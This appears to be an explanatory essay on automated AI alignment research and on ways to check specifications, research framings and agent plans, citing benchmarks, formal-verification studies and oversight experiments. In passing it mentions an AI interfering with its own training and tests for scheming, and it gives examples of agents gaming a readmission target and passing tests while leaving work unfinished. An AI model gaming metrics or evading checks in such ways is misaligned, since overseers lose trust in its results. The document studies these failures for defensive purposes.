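After about five studies, more studies of the same kind barely reduce the risk. Researchers also could not detect the problem from the results, because about nine studies in ten come out "safe" both when the system is safe and when the assumption is false. Varying the assumption would help much more. If five studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, ten "safe" results would leave a risk of about 1%.

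Real studies may share several assumptions, some of which may be unknown. Studies are also linked when the agents that carry them out are built from the same model, much as programs written by one model often fail on the same inputs. These links can change suddenly. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out could become unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues note that engineers who write safety cases have proposed diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a diagram would have prevented the mistake in the ten-study example if somebody had noticed the shared assumption and included it.

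### Ten failures that people had already defined

The evidence on AI agents' alignment research is most encouraging where people have set the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems in small open models. These included deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy). Each problem already had public benchmarks. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt and up to 48 hours for the whole search.

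The researchers designed the score to be hard to raise by accident or by cheating. It combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing mostly held up on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

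Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favoured the agents, because people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. In a more informative comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents didn't need help choosing an approach once they had the goal and the benchmarks.

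The agents needed well-chosen benchmarks. When they optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. Even if the agents, the training and the computing all worked as before, the result depended on how people had defined success. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. They write that the agents would have "nothing to hill-climb against" for a failure that nobody has yet recognised.

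### Choosing experiments and choosing proposals

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a larger share of a researcher's judgement. Its eight tasks come from AI research in general, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent wrote the programs in every run, so that a model's programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and computing limits, and the researchers compared each model with the best expert attempt.

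They measured efficiency by the computing needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 processor-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Unlike the researchers who submitted ideas to Chen and colleagues, these experts could learn from each result and try again, so this is much stronger evidence that a model can match people at choosing experiments.

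The models were still weak at interpreting results. The people behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. The models also chose only their experiments, not the problem or the measure of success.

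For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the measure of success. They told the model that its work would be scored but not how, and it could no longer check its progress against the score. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057 times. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had always known the measure, so the lower figures don't show how the models would compare with people who also had to guess it. Both models almost always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test data. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

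Choosing which research to do is closer to pure framing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. An earlier Claude model wrote the proposals in response to questions like those behind real projects. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did not clearly beat the 50% expected from random guessing.

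Skill at other work did not seem to help much. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank models.

The human scores are not very reliable either. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Discussion and the filter for confidence raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores raised it further. These filters are a reasonable way to find cases on which experts agree, but they leave out the close decisions researchers often face. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had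 not been able to search the web. More time might change both people's and models' scores.

### What counted as the right answer

The three results are compatible, because the models had to make different decisions and the researchers judged them in different ways.

| | Chen and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn | Baig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fixed in advance | The failure and its benchmarks | The problem and its score | The questions and the proposals |
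| What the AI chose | A training method | A series of experiments | The better of two proposals |
| What counted as right | Scores on tests, including hidden ones | Score on a hidden test | Experts' preference |
| Feedback during the work | Yes | Yes, except when withheld | None |

A model that can try an idea, see a score and try again doesn't need to judge well the first time. Chen and colleagues gave models this chance, as did Jaffe and Sherburn. A model that compares two proposals gets one attempt and no feedback, so the low scores on *TASTE* could reflect poor judgement, the lack of feedback, or both. In the experiment with the hidden measure, efficiency roughly halved though the tasks were otherwise the same, which suggests that feedback on a known score matters.

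*TASTE* also differs from the first two studies in what counts as a correct answer. Those studies judged a method or experiment by whether the trained model did better on a test that the agent had not seen, while *TASTE* judged an answer by whether experts agreed with it. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which would produce better research. If the experts shared a mistaken view of what matters, a model with the same view would score well and a model that had noticed the mistake would score worse. Such a mistake is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but because it is possible, even a perfect score would not show that a model could be trusted with the framing.

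Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better standard. Researchers could give an agent the early notes and code from a completed project too recent to be in its training data, then compare its decisions with what people later found. This would give a right answer that doesn't depend on opinion, but only for questions someone has already settled.

### Reasons for optimism

Good judgement may carry over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. The hidden-measure experiment offers some support. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both knew the measure, and about nine times when neither did, so the newer model's advantage did not depend on knowing the measure. Models are also getting better at predicting experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy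 of a simple guess based on the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

Developers could deliberately train for such predictions, since they can check each one. But Bowkis and colleagues note that a model which learns to predict the results of honesty tests has learned about honesty only if the tests measure it. They also argue that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so the quality of AI writing, which some people take as evidence that skills spread to fuzzy tasks, reveals little about tasks where human judgement is poor. To show that judgement had carried over, researchers would need some way to evaluate the harder task. They could divide it into parts that people can judge, but they would then have to combine the answers, and the answers may share assumptions.

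Human judgement is not a very high standard to beat. Experienced safety researchers hardly agreed on the proposals until they had discussed them, and doctors prescribed harmful heart drugs based on a plausible proxy. An AI system that made framing errors somewhat less often than people would be an improvement, especially if the alternative were a hurried decision by a small team. The comparison is less favourable if the system's errors are harder to find or if every copy makes the same ones.

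AI can also examine far more alternatives than people can afford to. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. A developer could use the savings to repeat a safety study under many sets of assumptions. In the ten-study example, this would reduce the risk far more than repeating the study under one set.

Agents may not explore widely unless somebody tells them to. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used a single family of techniques. Chen and colleagues then ran two searches in which another AI model rejected any proposal that wasn't new enough. The winning methods were more original than the human ideas for the same problems. In the simulated conversations, the new method worked much better than the usual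 one for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

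## Tests for a specification before anything is built on it

AI agents did well in the alignment experiments when people had already defined success carefully. Programmers and mathematicians also depend on a good definition of success, so it makes sense to test a specification or theorem statement before anyone works from it. Most of these tests don't require a finished program or proof.

The faulty sorting specification, for example, requires only that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

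### Right answers and wrong answers

An engineer can start with inputs for which she already knows the correct output. A sorting specification should accept the output 1, 2, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2, and the faulty one does. It should also reject wrong outputs. The faulty specification rejects the unsorted list 3, 1, 2, but it accepts an empty list and the list 1, 2, which is missing a number. This test therefore finds the fault only if somebody tries a wrong output that is in order.

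The repaired specification has two conditions:

- Each number occurs in the output exactly as many times as in the input.
- No number in the output is smaller than the one before it.

The words "exactly as many times" are necessary. If the specification required only that the two lists contain the same numbers, a program could turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and still satisfy it. For the input 3, 1, 2, the repaired version accepts only 1, 2, 3.

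A computer can generate the wrong answers needed to test a specification. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes a tool that makes small changes to a right answer, such as dropping or inserting a number. If the tool drops any number from 1, 2, 3, the faulty sorting specification accepts the remaining list because it is still in order. This exposes the fault even if nobody has thought of the empty list.

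Formal specifications often contain conditions about every possible number, which a computer can't check one by one. Lahiri's tool instead writes a small program that only returns the chosen output, then uses the Dafny language's verifier to check whether that program meets the specification. The verifier should accept the correct outputs. The specification's score is the share of altered outputs that the verifier rejects. Researchers call this method symbolic specification testing.

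In Lahiri's study, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the numbers that two lists share. It required every number in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4, 5. The specification rejected the altered answer 6 but accepted 4 alone and 5 alone, and it scored 0.6. Human reviewers had labelled it strong. Lahiri later pointed out that it also accepts the empty list. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification by requiring every shared number to be in the result.

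The tool could handle only 64 of 153 specifications, partly because some kinds of condition were hard for the verifier to check. On most of those 64, its results agreed with the human labels. It also found at least three specifications that reviewers had wrongly labelled strong. In three other cases the example was wrong. In one, someone copying the tests had entered 25 instead of 125 as the cube of 5. A failed test shows that the specification and the example disagree, so someone then has to work out which is wrong.

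Testing a specification only on valid inputs and correct outputs misses many faults. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications this way, 77% passed. When they added invalid inputs and wrong outputs, 58% did. Many of the wrong outputs came from programs that competitors had submitted, so they represented mistakes that people make.

### Conditions that nothing can satisfy

A specification can also hold only because nothing satisfies its conditions. If a precondition rules out every input, any program meets the specification, and if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. The basic test is to find at least one example that satisfies all the preconditions or assumptions.

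The faulty sorting specification passes this test, because the list 1, 2, 3 satisfies it. An engineer could go further and check whether a program that ignores its input can meet the specification. A program that always returns an empty list meets the faulty version. No program that ignores its input can meet the repaired version, because no single list is a rearrangement of two inputs that contain different numbers.

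Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, checked for empty theorems while translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. Once a theorem has a proof, their software replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

One theorem concerned the points in the plane where the Fresnel integral equals zero. The reference work lists these points by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them from left to right. Some of them lie arbitrarily close to the left edge of the region, so there is no leftmost point to start the list, and the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other. Lean accepted the proof and every AI judge in the comparison called the statement faithful, so only the check for empty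 theorems found the mistake.

This version of the check comes late because it needs a finished proof. A simpler version flags statements that a trivial proof method can settle, but on a set of graduate-level problems, 10 of its 23 flags were false alarms.

### Small changes that should matter

Another test is to change part of an example and see whether the result changes. Suppose the input 3, 1, 2 has the output 1, 2, 3, and the input is replaced with 9, 8, 7. The faulty sorting specification still accepts 1, 2, 3 because it never refers to the input. This directly reveals the cause of the empty-list fault, and it also catches the program that overwrites every list with 1, 2, 3. The repaired specification rejects the changed pair.

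The engineer can test her examples by deliberately introducing an error into the specification. If she changes the second condition of the repaired version to require each number to be larger than the one before it, the specification becomes wrong for lists with repeats. If all her examples still give the same results, none of them contains a repeat, and she should add one that does.

Nair and colleagues made changes of this kind to a specification that asks for any integer larger than the input x. They tested each version on three inputs, with two right and two wrong outputs for each.

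| Version | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output larger than x (original) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Output at least x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Output exactly x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Original, but only for positive x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |

Each change lowered a different score, so an engineer who left out one of the three measurements would have missed one of the faults.

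### A second formalisation

A second person or AI model can formalise the same request without seeing the first attempt, and a computer can then try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. Suppose the first version of a sorting specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, while the second also requires it to be a rearrangement of the input. A search for differences would soon find the input 3, 1, 2 with an empty output, which only the first version accepts. If both writers forgot to mention the input, though, their versions would agree and the fault would remain.

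*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a limited form of this check to 3,037 programming problems in Lean. The researchers gave each specification two versions of its postcondition. One stated which outputs are correct, and the other could be run as a program to check any particular output. They tested the second version, and AI judges reviewed both. AI agents then tried to prove that the two versions agreed on every valid input. These attempts exposed errors in 31 problems (1%), all of which had passed the tests and the AI review.

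One of the researchers also reviewed 300 of the problems without help from AI. Of the 14 known specification errors in these problems, the review found 12 and the proof attempts found five, including three that both found. In the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, the agents had already proved the two versions equivalent, because both contained the same mistake. This is unsurprising, since the pipeline produced the second version from the first. Someone who wrote the second version from the original problem would have been more likely to avoid the mistake, although the experiments with many programmers suggest that separate writers can also make the same one.

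The proof attempts exposed one error that is hard to see by reading. A pair of brackets was missing, so Lean grouped a condition differently from how a person would read it, and the specification rejected every output. The tests missed this because they ran only the other version.

Failing to prove that two specifications are equivalent doesn't show that they differ. In an example from Nair and colleagues, the task is to add x and y. GPT-5.6's specification required the output to equal x + y, while the reference required the output minus x minus y to equal zero. An automatic search found no proof of equivalence. Nair and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because the two conditions look like the same equation rearranged.

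As printed, however, the reference accepts any program, so the two versions are not equivalent. It requires only that some number exist which, if it is the program's output, is the correct sum. Suppose a program is given 2 and 3 to add and returns 999. The number 7 is not the program's output, so the "if" does not apply, and 7 satisfies the requirement. Testing the reference on a single wrong answer would have exposed the problem.

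### Translating back into ordinary language

Someone who hasn't seen the original request can translate the formal specification back into ordinary language, and a second person can compare the translation with the request. The faulty sorting specification would be translated as "returns a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it". A careful reader would notice that the source of the numbers is missing, but a reader who already knows the program is for sorting could easily fill in the missing condition without realizing it. The repaired specification would be translated as "returns the same numbers, each as many times as before, in ascending order", which matches the request.

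Mei and Douglas removed the programmers' comments from each Lean statement so that the AI model translating it into English had to rely on the code. A different model compared the English with the source. They also asked an AI judge to compare the Lean statement with the source directly.

AI judges miss many faults when they work alone. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex missed 26% of faulty specifications, though it was judging its own work, which may have made it more lenient. In the AuXSpec project, the specification judges objected in only about 2–4% of their verdicts on work that had passed the tests, and they had accepted every error that the proofs and the human reviewer later found. One judge identified a defect, then accepted it on a second reading.

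Mei and Douglas therefore combined the two AI readings with the check for empty theorems and a numerical check, which calculates both sides of a formula at sample points. They flagged a statement if it failed any of these checks. The table compares this combined method with a single reading by GPT-5.5.

| Statements | Wrong among those accepted, all checks | Wrong among those accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct ones flagged, all checks | Correct ones flagged, GPT-5.5 alone |
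|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45% | 18% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38% | 11% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 15% | 8% |

The combination included a reading by GPT-5.5, so it could hardly have accepted more errors than GPT-5.5 alone. It is useful only if the improvement is large enough to justify the extra flags. The results in the first row may also look better than they should, because Mei and Douglas assembled that set themselves and included errors modelled on their own past mistakes.

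False alarms were less common than the table suggests, because some of the labels were wrong. When experts reviewed the flagged graduate problems, they found real defects in about 60 statements labelled correct and judged 35 flags to be false alarms. The numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and all 41 had defects. But this check applies only to statements that a computer can evaluate at particular points, and it can miss a formula that covers too narrow a range of inputs. The figures also don't show how much back-translation contributed, because they combine its results with those of the direct reading.

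### Showing the user examples

Most users can't read a formal specification, so the tool TiCoder asks them to judge examples of disputed outputs instead. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder and tried it with simulated users. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues then tried it with people.

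TiCoder has an AI model write several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user says whether the expected result in that test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. For example, one request was for a program that recognises lowercase sequences joined with an underscore. The user might have to decide whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. A user who wanted exactly two sequences would say no, which rules out every program that accepts three.

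In the study with people, 15 participants each completed three tasks, deciding for each one which of five suggested programs, if any, was correct. Accuracy rose from 40% to 84% when TiCoder first asked two yes-or-no questions, and participants also reported less mental effort on those tasks. Nine of the 15 came from academia, although Lahiri later described the whole group as professional developers.

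A second version of TiCoder asked participants to supply the expected output themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. One task was to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from a list. For 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, but half of the participants who had to supply it wrote 3. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer accepted it. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it. After a wrong reply, TiCoder discards all the correct programs.

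In a larger test, a reference solution answered TiCoder's questions in place of a user. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which its top suggestion was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Real users would probably gain less, since the reference solution never makes a mistake.

A similar tool could show users some of the outputs that a specification accepts. Almost any user who saw an empty list accepted as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2 would notice the sorting fault without having to read the formal specification.

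Examples can also prompt people to think of a requirement they hadn't stated. Lahiri describes a user who wants the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], and the user says no, which settles how to handle repeats. The request had left that open. But TiCoder asks only about cases where its candidate programs differ, so an assumption built into all of them goes unchecked.

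### Where these tests are enough

These methods compare a specification with examples, with another reading of the request or with a person's judgement. They can show that the specification doesn't match what somebody meant, but not whether what they meant was sensible. Suppose a clinic asks for a program that lists patients by waiting time, longest first. A specification that matches the request would pass every test, because the examples, the second formalisation and the request itself all use waiting time. If the clinic ought to see the sickest patients first, the tests won't reveal it. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost would have been just as hard to fault with these tests, because insurance records contain plenty of correct cost figures to check it against.

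The same goes for an assumption that nobody questions. Engineers could have tested the specification of Ariane 5's inertial system with thousands of examples from Ariane 4 flights and found nothing wrong.

Mathematics is a partial exception, because a calculation can sometimes show that the intended claim is false, whereas no such calculation can show which patients a clinic should see first. One of the graduate problems that Mei and Douglas examined stated that a single constant C could limit a certain error for all inputs to a class of functions. For the function eᶻ, one case of the claim requires |z| to be at most C|z|² whenever |z| is at most 1. At z = 0.01, C must be at least 100, and at z = 0.001 it must be at least 1,000, so no constant works. The Lean statement translated this false claim faithfully, and all the AI judges accepted it. Only the numerical check flagged it.

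The tests work best when other people have already settled what counts as correct, as with a published file format, a programming contest or a table of standard formulas, because an engineer can then collect many correct answers and recognise wrong ones. Some errors will still get through. Wang and colleagues used their tests and AI judges to train two models to write specifications, then had experts review 100 that had passed. Ten were wrong, all because they misstated which inputs are valid. That error rate may be tolerable in training data for another AI model, but software that shuts down a reactor would need much closer review.

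These tests are less useful when nobody knows the right answers in advance. For instance, alignment researchers who design a test for scheming have no known examples of a highly capable scheming system to try it on.

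## Reviewing the framing before and during the work

The clinic's waiting list would pass every test of its specification, even though it fails to put the sickest patients first. To find that kind of error, somebody has to question the aim and the assumptions behind it. Engineers, journal editors and medical researchers have procedures for this, most of which predate AI agents. Software developers have begun to try similar procedures on agents' plans.

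### Inspections and hazard analysis

In a requirements inspection, a small group reads the requirements before anyone designs the system. Michael Fagan developed the method at IBM in the 1970s for designs and code, and engineers later applied it to requirements. A moderator chooses the reviewers, the author explains the background, and each reviewer studies the document alone. The group then meets to record defects without trying to fix them. Afterwards the author fixes them and the moderator checks the fixes.

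How reviewers read a document seems to matter more than the meeting where they discuss it. In an experiment published by Porter, Votta and Basili in 1995, graduate students looked for faults in requirements documents. Teams whose members each searched for a particular class of fault, such as missing functions, found about a third more faults than teams using a general checklist. The checklist was no better than reading without a method, and the meetings produced no net gain in faults found. But the researchers could only score faults they already knew about, so the experiment doesn't show how well inspection finds an assumption that nobody has questioned.

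Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each function. For an aircraft's reverse thrust, "no" leads them to ask what could stop it from working after landing. That question gives them a reason to examine the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves along the runway, which proved false at Warsaw. The guide words only prompt the question, so someone on the team still has to know that wheels may not turn on a wet runway.

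Hazard analysis is hard to evaluate because nobody can count the hazards a team missed until they cause trouble. Finding a hazard may also not be enough to prevent an accident. Analysts had listed the sensor problem that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander, but then accepted the contractor's assurances about it.

Some requirements also emerge only during the work. Lutz and Mikulski criticise treating requirements discovery as a phase that a good process can complete. Besides the spacecraft problems that led to new software, they found seven critical in-flight problems that engineers solved with new operating procedures, such as never sending two streams of data at once. They recommend working on requirements throughout a system's life and adding recurring misunderstandings to inspection checklists. Where a mistake would be severe, they advise changing the software instead of relying on operators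 to remember a new rule.

### Journals that review the question first

A registered report is a study that a journal first reviews before the results exist. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes two rounds of review. In the first, researchers submit their question, any preliminary evidence and their proposed methods, and reviewers judge whether the question is important and whether the methods could answer it. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. The second review checks whether they followed it and whether they interpreted the results responsibly.

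The main advantage of reviewing the framing early is that a reviewer who dislikes the outcome measure can suggest a better one while the researchers can still use it, whereas ordinary peer review happens after the work is done.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) is the best-known evidence that the registered report format changes what journals publish. It compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports in psychology with the first hypothesis in a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

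The format may not account for the whole difference. Researchers chose it themselves, perhaps more often for hypotheses they doubted, and many early registered reports repeated earlier studies. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%, although these combined registered reports with studies whose plans no journal had reviewed. The figures suggest that researchers using the format hid fewer negative results or searched less for a favourable analysis. This is only indirect evidence about framing, because a study can report its results honestly and still address a badly chosen question.

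Soderberg and colleagues came closer to measuring framing quality. According to the Center for Open Science, 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the others covered similar topics in the same journals. Each researcher read one paper of each kind and rated the question and methods before seeing the results. Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis but slight for the novelty of the question.

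The studies were not randomly assigned to a format, so more careful researchers may have been more willing to use registered reports. The sample also left out proposals that reviewers rejected or authors abandoned. The Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, calls the evidence preliminary. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* concludes from the same study that registered reports are at least no worse than ordinary papers. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review presented at the SIPS psychology conference, still described the evidence on the format as limited.

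Approving a plan early can also commit researchers to a bad question. They may realise only after seeing some data that they should have asked something else. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that authors can make only minor changes to an approved plan, with the editor's permission, but can add exploratory analyses to the final paper. This lets them report what else they learned without presenting it as what they set out to test. If the original question was pointless, though, they still have to answer it or withdraw the paper.

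This sort of commitment could be especially useful for research by AI agents, which can fit 100 statistical models and report only one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends registering plans for experiments in which agents are the participants, but nobody seems to have tested this proposal.

### Stating what a medical study estimates

Drug regulators in many countries follow guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its E9(R1) guideline, adopted in 2019, asks researchers to define the quantity a trial will estimate, called the estimand, before they choose a statistical method. The definition covers:

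- the treatments being compared
- the patients the question is about
- the outcome measured for each patient
- how to handle events that affect the outcome or its meaning, such as stopping treatment
- the summary used to compare the groups, such as a difference in percentages.

Suppose a trial tests whether phone calls from nurses keep patients from returning to hospital within 30 days of going home. A patient who dies at home on day 10 will not return. If the researchers count her as having stayed out of hospital, her death makes the treatment look better. They could instead count either a death or a return as a failure. A statistician could do both calculations perfectly, but they answer different questions. The guideline requires researchers to choose between them in advance.

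When researchers have only existing records, they can write the protocol for the randomised trial they would have liked to run, called a target trial. The protocol states who could enter, which treatments would be compared, how they would be assigned, when follow-up would start and end, what the outcome would be, which effect the researchers want to estimate, and how they would analyse the data. They then imitate each item as closely as the records allow. When researchers reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study this way, they reached a very different answer about hormones and heart disease.

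The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the approach on a larger scale. In 2023, its researchers reported using insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the trials' results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the data allowed them to imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. This difference fits the idea that many disagreements arise because a trial and its imitation address different questions, but it is weaker evidence than the overall figure because the researchers divided the trials after the main analysis. All 32 questions came from existing trials, so the project tested whether researchers could answer a given question, not whether they could choose a good one. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of the ICH guideline, which would mean comparing similar trials planned with and without it.

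### A task contract for a hospital's agent

An invented example shows how these procedures might apply to AI agents. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 heart failure patients home each year and readmits 200 of them within 30 days. A manager asks an agent to cut this readmission rate from 20% to 15%. The agent can read patient records, draft instructions for staff and arrange follow-up care.

The manager has a good reason to care about the rate. Since 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has paid less to hospitals with more readmissions than expected. But the rate could fall without patients being any better off. A hospital can keep a returning patient in a bed "for observation" without formally admitting them, and a patient who dies at home never comes back. Suppose the agent's changes lead to these results:

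| What happened within 30 days | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmitted the patient | 200 | 150 |
| Patient returned but stayed only for observation | 20 | 60 |
| Patient died without returning | 30 | 40 |
| Patient remained alive and out of hospital | 750 | 750 |

The agent has met its target, but no more patients are alive and out of hospital than before, and 10 more have died without being readmitted. Researchers disagree about whether something similar happened under Medicare's programme and whether it led to more deaths among heart failure patients.

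A task contract could rule out this kind of success before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues describe one as a record of the intended outcome, what the task excludes, the evidence required, the limits on resources and what the agent has authority to do. The people in charge fix the contract before planning begins, so that the criteria for success don't change along with the plan. The hospital's contract might state:

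- Outcome: more patients are alive and out of hospital 30 days after going home.
- Exclusions: the agent may not change how the hospital classifies stays, or delay a necessary admission.
- Evidence: an analyst outside the project will count deaths, readmissions and observation stays, including stays at other hospitals.
- Authority: the agent may draft call lists and letters, but a doctor must approve any change in treatment.

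Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed agent runs and judged that a task contract could have addressed the error in 64 of them (67%), compared with 31 (33%) for human review. They based these judgements on the logs and did not rerun the agents with contracts in place. The original brief was rarely at fault, so a contract would mostly have helped by exposing where the agent departed from the brief.

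The hospital's problem is a faulty brief, and a contract helps only if whoever writes it notices the fault. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) uses contracts to check whether an altered test still sets an agent the same task, but warns that contracts "do not discover the correct task definition". If the manager writes only "readmissions below 15%" into the contract, it will hold the work to the wrong target.

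It is also unclear how much detail a contract should include. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a Data & Society report, describes a computational biology team that debated how detailed its prompts should be. The scientists left much of the method to the agent when they wrote a short prompt, but risked doing the important thinking themselves when they wrote a long one. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

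An early contract can also lock in a bad framing. The hospital could borrow a rule from registered reports and let the agent propose a change, with reasons, but require a named person to approve it. The original wording should stay on record so that everyone can see when the definition of success has changed.

### Approving a plan

The agent now writes a plan. It will train a model on past records to predict which patients are likely to return, then have nurses phone the 10% of patients at highest risk two days after they go home. The manager has to decide whether to approve the plan.

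Developers already do something similar with coding agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that working out a plan with the agent was one of four ways they supervised it. The developers used agents heavily, and 12 of them worked at the researchers' own company, so other users may be less careful.

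*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tested a tool designed to make plan review more thorough. The tool marks an agent's assumptions, decisions and criteria for success so that a developer can comment on each one. Sixteen developers reviewed plans for two new features in a bookmark manager, using the tool for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. Agents then implemented all 32 approved plans without further help.

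| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from first plan to approval | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Developers' requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Builds that passed the tests of required behaviour | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

When developers used Waypoint, they examined the substance of the plan more closely, and the agents followed more of their requests. The measure of requests followed covers only those that were in the approved plan and that the researchers could trace in the finished work. But another 16 builds made without any plan also passed every test. The researchers had chosen tasks with clear requirements, so developers had little chance to catch a wrong aim. The tests also left out the user interface, and one build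 passed all of them even though the agent had stopped before making the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

Developers were more willing to let the agent go ahead after using Waypoint, but did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code. Some of their extra confidence may therefore have come from the format. In separate interviews with ten practitioners, Felder and colleagues found that six skimmed plans or limited their reading time, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter".

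*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an earlier experiment, gives more reason to doubt that approval catches errors. In it, 248 people supervised an AI assistant on everyday tasks such as banking and travel. Three of the six plans were good and three had flaws. Of the participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. Those who could edit them improved one of the flawed plans but made all three good ones slightly worse. The participants were paid online workers and the assistant is now old, so professionals reviewing plans in their own field may do better.

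Even a good plan needs checking again during the work, because an agent may not follow it. *From Plan to Action* (2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that plans affected success, but that agents often struggled to follow them.

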